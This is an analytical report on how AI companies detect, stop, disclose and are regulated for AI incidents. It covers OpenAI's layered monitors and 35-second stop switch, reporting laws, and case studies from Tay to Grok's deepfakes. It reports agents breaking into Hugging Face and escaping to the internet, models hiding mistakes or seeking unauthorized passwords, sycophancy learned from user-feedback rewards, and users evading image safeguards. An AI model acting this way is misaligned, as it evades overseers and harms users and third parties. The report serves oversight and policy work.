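OpenAI's governance framework summarizes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which follows much the same sequence. A report can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it describes a safety incident and how serious the incident is. Response teams then look for the cause, contain the damage and work on a lasting fix, while the company checks whether it has to tell the authorities.

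The summary includes no severity levels or time limits. The last step, a retrospective, is optional, and OpenAI "may" hold one "if needed". O'Brien and colleagues treat that review as part of the process because its lessons improve the next round of preparation.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, is more specific about the company's research systems and describes several layers of monitoring. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security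 and research teams. They should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule is much easier to apply to research than to a popular product. At 100 million conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 100,000 raises 1,000 false alarms daily. If each takes half an hour to clear, that is 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. The company can't stop the whole product for every alarm, so it needs narrower corrections, such as blocking one account.

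### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch connected to every research job that runs a model. The switch stops the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, and output also stops if the switch fails.

OpenAI's stop takes effect in the shared infrastructure that runs its models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores its permission checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

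A large group of agents can take many more actions than a person in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each agent in a group that size acted every ten seconds, the group would take 35,000 actions before the switch worked.

Even so, the switch is probably not the slowest part of the response. On September 20, 2026, when a model in training reached the internet, monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports. Under the August rule, staff who couldn't clear a critical alert should have paused the job within half an hour. In two and a half hours, the 10,000 agents in the example would take 9 million actions. A faster switch would have helped a lot if staff had trouble finding and stopping the job, but very little if they spent most of that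 time deciding what to do.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in looked more like the graded approach that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. It first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

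### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, and the framework covers how the company responds to safety incidents. Amodei has promised that the outside evaluators working inside the company will report incidents, which would make them harder to keep secret.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deals mostly with what happens before release. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels and poses a serious risk to the public that safeguards don't cover, the company aims to share information with the appropriate governments, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so. As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have published a halt time or disclosure targets comparable to OpenAI's.

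### Bans, bounties and warnings

The usual response to misuse is to ban the account. OpenAI has AI agents and human reviewers look for customers who use its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or who try to copy the models. 日本時事新聞 notes that the agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

Banning a user protects future victims but doesn't help anyone the user has already attacked. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organizations. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The warnings mattered because a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords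 or look for stolen data.

Companies also publish threat reports describing misuse they have stopped, to help others recognize the methods. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Nobody knows how many networks it missed, so the count is an incomplete measure of success.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find problems before attackers do. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* invites researchers to report security flaws and pays for useful reports. Since 2025, the maximum reward has been $100,000, for the most serious flaws. People can also report security incidents, but they must share the information "unconditionally", so they can't demand payment first. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its new safeguards. Google's bounty for AI products excludes jailbreaks and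 asks users to report them through the product. Other buyers also pay well for serious unpublished flaws, so bounties rely partly on finders who would rather not sell to criminals.

AI models now find many flaws in other people's software, so AI companies also have a duty to report flaws to others. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, when a security engineer finds a flaw, a second engineer checks the report before it goes out. The company prefers to report flaws privately to the software's maintainers rather than on public bug trackers, where attackers could read about them before they are fixed. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has also drawn up a five-stage plan, based on the programming language PHP, for handling the growing number of such flaws. The plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, which seems sensible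 because they know which users would suffer most from an attack.

### Apologies and post-mortems

A post-mortem can show rivals how to avoid the same mistake, which an apology doesn't do, though an apology can still be worth having. Software engineers often write "blameless" post-mortems, which concentrate on why a mistake was easy to make, because staff who expect punishment will hide what they know.

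xAI apologized in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, and blamed a change to the software that supplied the bot's instructions. OpenAI published a long explanation after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

A company that investigates itself can leave out its most embarrassing findings. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI therefore brought in the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own reports. OpenAI's full report appeared on August 26, 52 days after the company began treating the matter as a security incident.

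### Six business days, twelve, or longer

Many incidents never become security breaches. A model may hide a mistake or look for passwords it has no permission to use, and nobody outside the company would notice. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out a voluntary process the company will use to disclose such cases.

Any employee can propose a case. Staff then put it on one of three tracks, as described by Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*:

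- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, OpenAI will take longer. This track is mostly for complicated cases that involve other organizations.

The incidents that matter most to outsiders are therefore likely to fall on the track with no fixed target. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse, because naming a victim or a software flaw too early can invite more attacks. It says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons.

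If staff disagree about whether to publish, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides, and overruled employees can appeal to senior leaders. Everyone involved in these decisions works for OpenAI, so letting overruled employees take the case to one of the outside evaluators would provide a stronger check.

The targets also can't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. OpenAI published six cases of its models' behavior with the framework and said it had observed them in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October, 11 months before, so OpenAI apparently took months to notice some of them. It now searches for such cases instead of waiting for employees to propose them.

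### What the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents are narrower than OpenAI's voluntary commitment. The main duties come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice.

| Law | What a developer must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
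| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| | A death | The same | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |

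California sets a shorter deadline when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state also requires the largest developers to send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. "Catastrophic" harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

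The deception clause is the only part of California's definition that can apply before any harm has occurred. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to bring out that behavior. The developer therefore has to judge whether the deception shows that higher risk and whether it happened in such a test, and each judgment leaves room for an answer that avoids a report.

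Company A's hypothetical incident shows how much the reporting rules differ. If nobody was hurt, California would probably require a report only if the stolen chip secrets were worth more than $1 billion. In the EU, the same thefts might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the company would have five days to report them.

The reporting deadlines also start at different points. The EU's runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and California's runs from discovery. New York's governor described that state's 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company could delay the start by investigating slowly. The EU code handles incomplete knowledge better because it provides for a short first report, updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days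 of resolving it.

None of these reports automatically goes to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out a gap in the European rules. When OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts, the event didn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. OpenAI's voluntary framework is useful mainly for incidents like this one.

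OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A company has little to lose by reporting an incident that is already in the news, so this is weak evidence that it would report one nobody knew about.

### Penalties and federal law

The maximum fines vary widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York lowered its maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, in amendments that brought its law closer to California's. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $35 billion takes in California's $1 million maximum in about 15 minutes, while its maximum EU fine would be just over $1 billion.

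There has been little enforcement so far. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI might have broken California's AI safety law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face hack and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating.

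Federal law could still displace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a single national standard. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress doesn't seem to have passed a law that does. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict. OpenAI wants governments to harmonize their rules, which would spare companies from preparing several reports about one event.

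Congress has also considered more direct powers. A "Kill Switch Act" was before it in August 2026, according to Forkast, a news site.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and harmed someone in the other, the victim could mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But a government can explain only what it knows, so the channel depends on companies promptly reporting incidents to their own governments.

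### Why withdrawing a model is hard

Once customers have built a model into their work, switching it off can also cause harm. A hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages may have no staff free to do the job by hand. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise companies to put the right to restrict a model into their contracts and to arrange backups in advance. Exempting essential customers, as Company A did, is also risky because it gives attackers a good reason to steal those customers' accounts.

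Ordinary users can become attached to a model too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. The replacement was a product decision. If OpenAI had to withdraw a model in an emergency, it would face the same complaints from people who had seen no sign of danger.

Keeping the previous version ready makes the decision to withdraw a faulty model much easier, because customers then lose some quality instead of the whole service. This helps only if the older model doesn't have the same fault.

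If the weights are public, the developer can take down its own copy, ask sites that host other copies to remove them, and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to that version. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their plan for this reason. They also warned that a developer can lose control of even a closed model if business partners hold copies of the weights.

Rivals may also take the company's customers. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Attackers can switch models as easily as customers can. If 70% of them would move to an equally capable rival, shutting a model down prevents only 30% of the harm they would do with it. A shutdown does more good when the model itself is misbehaving, but a rival's model might have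 the same fault, so a company has good reason to tell its competitors what it found.

Lawyers give companies reasons to say little, since anything a company publishes can become evidence in a lawsuit. The states' demands after the Hugging Face hack made lawsuits more likely. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the German wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

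Better evidence on this point comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that companies often let lawyers direct the investigation so that its findings would stay confidential in court. Those lawyers then frequently told the investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations. The company could end up with no written account of how to prevent another breach, either for its own use or to share with other companies.

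### Do such plans work?

Nobody seems to have tested AI incident plans against a comparison group, and there have been too few serious incidents to compare companies that have plans with companies that don't. The evidence is mostly a handful of cases like OpenAI's response on September 20, where detecting the problem worked well but stopping it didn't.

There is more data on incident response in cybersecurity. IBM's 2022 survey of data breaches put the average cost at $3.26 million for organizations with a response team and a regularly tested plan, and at $5.92 million for those with neither. Organizations that test their plans are probably better run in other ways too, and IBM sells help with breaches, so the plan may explain much less than the whole difference.

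Laws that require companies to tell customers about stolen data offer a cleaner comparison, because American states adopted them at different times. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that these laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average, a real but modest benefit. Customers could act on the warning, for example by cancelling a card. Public disclosure that a model hid its mistakes in training has to work mainly through regulators, researchers and rival companies, because members of the public can do much less with that information.

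A plane crash in 1974 shows why near misses should be reported. That December, a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and barely missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

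The US aviation regulator set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

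AI companies have no equivalent. California keeps incident reports out of public records and plans to publish anonymous summaries from 2027, but the office that receives the reports belongs to the same state government that can sue the companies. Anonymity would also be harder to provide than it is for airlines, of which there are dozens. Only a few companies could have filed a report about a frontier model that got out of its test environment, and their competitors would probably guess which one did.

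## Case reports of released products that went wrong

Without an anonymous system for reporting near misses, outsiders learn mostly from public failures. A case report can show what a company knew before a release, who noticed the problem and how long the company took to act, but not how common such failures are.

### Tay and Sydney

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company had some reason for confidence, since about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, its similar bot in China, and Microsoft had tested Tay with a range of users. But within hours, people on Twitter got Tay to repeat racist messages and then to produce its own. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologized and wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.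 A week later, staff accidentally put Tay back online during testing and removed it again. Microsoft never relaunched it, and the harm that remained was mostly screenshots of its offensive messages.

"Sydney" was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it added to Bing on February 7, 2023. Microsoft had received at least one warning, in November 2022, when someone trying an early version complained on the company's support forum that the bot was rude. After the launch, users posted hostile replies they had received, and Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a long conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

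Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model. On February 17, ten days after the launch, it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It began to loosen these caps within a week. The caps didn't repair the model, but they ended most conversations before the strange behavior could start. The episode upset some users, but nobody seems to have documented lasting harm.

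### An update that flattered its users

By April 2025, OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to improve its personality and helpfulness. That month's update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

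During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Made-up scores can show how this works. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 from the main signal and 6 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.6. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7. The two answers tie at 40%, so a fairly small change in the weight near that point could reverse what the model learns.

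Most of the evidence OpenAI had before the release was favorable. Its automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

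OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guide to how its models should behave had a section on avoiding sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, but sycophancy affected people who were using the product as intended.

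When good metrics conflicted with a few experts' unease, the company went with the metrics. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. In these tests OpenAI measures, among other things, how often users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model that had learned to win approval would be likely to win it in the test too. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether the answers were good for them.

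Users noticed quickly. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and its account gives these dates:

- **Thursday, April 24:** The release began, and it finished on Friday.
- **Sunday, April 27:** The company concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
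- **Monday, April 28:** It began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The first correction, a change of instructions, came a little over three days after the release began and was only a partial fix. The slower rollback removed the update itself. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared during the rollback and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, published on May 2, which reminded him of a good post-mortem after a service failure (Willison, 2025).

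In the second explanation, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even small updates. It also promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. This last change is the most important because it makes it easier for a worried tester to stop a release without numbers to prove the danger, which the engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch could not do. But OpenAI still decides how much a tester's concern should count, and the promise will be hardest to keep when a rival has just released something better.

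Nobody knows how much harm the update did, and OpenAI published no estimate. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the flattery led one in 100,000 of them to make a seriously bad decision, that would be 5,000 people, and the rollback would not have undone those decisions.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has an account on the social network X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can tag it in a conversation and get a public reply. X and xAI became sister companies in March 2025.

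xAI knew before July 2025 that a change to Grok's instructions could go badly wrong. In May, Grok had started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorized change by an employee. It promised to review such changes more carefully and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Late on July 7, xAI again changed the software that supplied Grok's instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread the posts widely, and xAI said it had noticed them that morning. That afternoon, about 16 hours after the change, it stopped the account from posting text replies.

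xAI traced the behavior to a few lines in Grok's instructions. One instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another instructed it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so extremist posts drew extremist replies. xAI removed those lines, deleted posts and apologized on July 12, but it could not stop people from sharing copies of the posts. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, partly because of other posts that insulted the country's president.

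The incident did not visibly slow the company, which presented its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts.

### Grok's sexualized images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of others, mostly women and girls, into sexualized images without their consent. The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the result of a five-month investigation under the country's privacy law.

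The abuse became possible in stages. Grok's account on X could create images from March 2025 and edit photographs from about April. By May, the news site 404 Media had reported that people were using it to undress women. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that better preserved a person's face. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including those that other people had posted.

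xAI's own assessment of privacy risks had mentioned that people might use its technology to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional creation of sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk. One of its precautions was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace and ban offenders. The commissioner found that xAI had not considered what would happen if a large number of people did it.

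xAI also saw no need to assess Grok's account on X separately, because it gave people another way to reach the same image tool. In one sense this was right, since the technology was the same. But an image made in the separate Grok app is private unless the user shares it, whereas the account on X posted its images in public, where the person shown and everyone else could see them. The commissioner found that most of the reported abuse had happened there.

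Other precautions look weak. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had to send the European Union yearly reports on the risks of its service, and none of the three it had published mentioned Grok. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

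Targets, other users and journalists raised the alarm. X and xAI told the commissioner that they became aware of the problem on December 28 and started their crisis procedure that day. They began searching for and removing such images. Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls, but Ars Technica reported that a user had asked the chatbot to write it.

The companies took 11 days, until January 8, to restrict the tool itself. They blamed "adversarial users" who used innocent-sounding words to get around the safeguards. Some people did this, but many didn't need to. Reuters counted 102 requests to put women in bikinis in ten minutes on January 2, and Grok carried out some of them in full.

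The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. Those dates almost exactly match the delay between the companies' discovery of the problem and their first restrictions on the tool, so by this estimate each day of delay added about 270,000 images. A news report put the total at 1.8 million for roughly the same period, or more than 160,000 a day. The commissioner did not endorse any particular figure.

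The main restrictions came in three steps:

1. On January 8, by the companies' account, xAI blocked Grok's account on X from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, and only paying subscribers could use the account to make images. News reports dated the limit to January 9. Everyone could still use the "Edit Image" button and the separate app and website.
2. On January 14, xAI extended the block on sexualized deepfakes to all versions of Grok and to paying users.
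3. By March 19, only paying users could make images with Grok Imagine in the app and on the website.

Limiting a tool to paying users greatly reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't make an abusive image less harmful. The British prime minister's office said the change had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

Soon after the first restrictions, Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. All three restored access by February 1, after X or xAI promised or made changes. The first two blocks may have hastened the restrictions of January 14. But the UK opened an investigation on January 12 and California's attorney general announced another on January 14, so it's hard to say which of these mattered.

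The restrictions reduced the abuse. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from the week around New Year. By January 13 and 14, the share was close to 10%. X later told the commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations" by Grok had fallen by about half. It didn't give the original total, and if that was in the millions, a very large number of violations would remain.

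They didn't stop it completely. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests, without giving their date, in which Grok made sexualized images even after the user said the person did not consent. Removing an image from X also doesn't remove copies that people have saved, so a victim may have to deal with them for years.

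### What the authorities have found about Grok

The Canadian commissioner found that X and xAI broke the privacy law by using people's personal information without valid consent, for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The commissioner also found that building in safeguards from the start would probably have prevented the harm at a similar cost, and that the response was too slow.

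The companies disagreed, arguing that users are mainly responsible for what they create and that the companies were taking all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. X cited the incident as evidence that its response procedure worked. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that its safeguards were good enough. They refused, but agreed to yearly outside audits and regular monitoring for new abuse. In June the commissioner still considered the case unresolved.

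Other inquiries are unfinished. Ofcom, the British regulator, has narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and has not yet decided whether X broke the law, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own case on January 26, as announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the site. Vergnolle reports that this case was still open in early December.

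French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February. Le Monde reported in March that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the value of X. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over sexualized images that a Grok user had made from photographs of them.

Lawmakers have moved faster than some regulators. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new rules as much as it needed to enforce existing ones. That doubt seems fair, because X already had a duty to assess risks when it added the button, and the investigation into whether it neglected that duty has taken more than ten months.

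### Lawsuits over suicide, delusion and violence

The claims against OpenAI in these cases are allegations, and no court seems to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused the harm. Matthew and Maria Raine filed one of the best-known suits in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which they allege encouraged his plans. OpenAI denied responsibility in its court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures.

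Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. If his parents are right, the rollback returned users to a version that also had serious problems.

Dozens of private suits have followed, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that some describe delusions that grew with long use, and others describe a suicide or a murder-suicide.

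On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general alleges in a press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed its own staff's safety warnings. He told reporters that OpenAI had "chosen the AI race" over children's safety.

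Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks, while OpenAI told consumers it was safe. The states want penalties and court-ordered changes to the product. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

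OpenAI responded to the states by citing its protections for young people, including parental controls, break reminders and models suited to a user's age. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. It said "no system can be perfect", but that it would keep working with experts and wanted policies for the whole industry rather than for one company.

Proving that a chatbot caused a death is difficult. About nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so a user's death alone is not evidence against the product. The plaintiffs' best evidence is the conversations, which can show what the chatbot told a person in danger. But even a terrible reply doesn't prove that the person would have lived without it. The states' consumer-protection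 claims are somewhat easier to prove, because the states can try to prove that OpenAI misled people about safety without proving what caused each death.

The suits may produce better evidence about competitive pressure than any published so far. OpenAI's post-mortem on the GPT-4o update doesn't mention competitors, but if the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal messages and test results. These might support Florida's claim about suppressed warnings, or show that staff raised concerns and managers dealt with them properly. A settlement could keep most of this evidence private. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, so OpenAI may face pressure to settle.

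### How the cases compare

The times in this table run from the release of the faulty product or feature to the first restriction on it.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Time to first action | Type of correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users and journalists | 16 hours | Shutdown | Microsoft never relaunched it |
| Bing's "Sydney", 2023 | Users and journalists | 10 days | Shorter conversations | Microsoft kept the product and loosened the limits |
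| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About 3 days | New instructions, then rollback | Old version restored; harm unknown |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Users; xAI says it noticed too | About 16 hours | Text replies switched off, instructions changed | Apology; next model presented a day later |
| Grok's sexualized images, 2025–26 | Targets, users and journalists | About 15 days | Limit to paying users, then wider blocks | Less abuse, but not an end to it; inquiries open |
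| ChatGPT and harm to users | Families, then state officials | No clear starting date | Parental controls and other safeguards | Lawsuits pending |

In all of these cases, people outside the company helped expose the problem. That is partly because a company that catches a fault before anyone else notices may fix it without telling the public. But it also means that the companies' monitoring wasn't enough to prevent public complaints.

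In most cases the companies also had some kind of warning, from a forum post about Bing to press reports about Grok months before the button appeared. It's easy to pick out the right warning afterward. OpenAI's testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out to be fine, and nobody has published how often this happens. Without that number, we can't tell how many good releases OpenAI would delay if it always acted on its testers' doubts.

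Several of the failures followed changes that looked minor. OpenAI expected its update to be fairly subtle, xAI changed a few lines of instructions, and X added a button for a tool that already existed. A review that mostly examines new models would miss changes like these.

The cases differ most in how hard the problem was to fix and who suffered in the meantime. OpenAI had a good earlier version ready, so its users lost little when it withdrew the update. xAI had no such version of its image editor, because the feature was the ability to edit photographs of strangers.

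Technical difficulty doesn't explain why xAI took so long, though. In July 2025 it had stopped Grok's account from posting text within a day. It could presumably have stopped the same account from posting images on December 28 and worked out a better fix afterward. It may have hoped that removing images one by one would be enough, or staff may have been away over the holidays. A less charitable explanation is that xAI acted faster in July because the antisemitic posts embarrassed it just before a major launch, while the images mostly harmed people who weren't its customers. This would fit the economics of externalities, but two incidents at one company aren't enough to establish it.

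### Counts of incidents

Two public databases collect many more cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies mostly on news reports that people submit and editors review. Stanford University's yearly AI Index reports that the database gained 233 incidents for 2024, then a record and 56% more than the year before, and 362 for 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the other, a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news stories.

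The number of recorded incidents can't show how often using AI causes harm, because it also depends on how much people use AI and how likely a harm is to reach the press and then the database. If people used AI twice as much and journalists became 50% more likely to report a given harm, the count would triple even if AI were no more dangerous per use.

The real figures could even be consistent with an improvement. The count for 2025 was about 2.4 times the count for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 800 million. If all AI use had grown eightfold and press coverage had stayed equally thorough, recorded incidents per user would have fallen by about 70%. But if journalists had lost interest in ordinary AI mistakes, the true rate might have risen.

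Entries also differ widely in how much harm they cover. OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026) concerns millions of images, while another entry might concern bad medical advice given to one person. The Grok entry follows the commissioner's report in June, but most of the harm it describes happened around New Year. A graph of entries by month would therefore show some of the harm months late, and could count it again for each new lawsuit or ruling.

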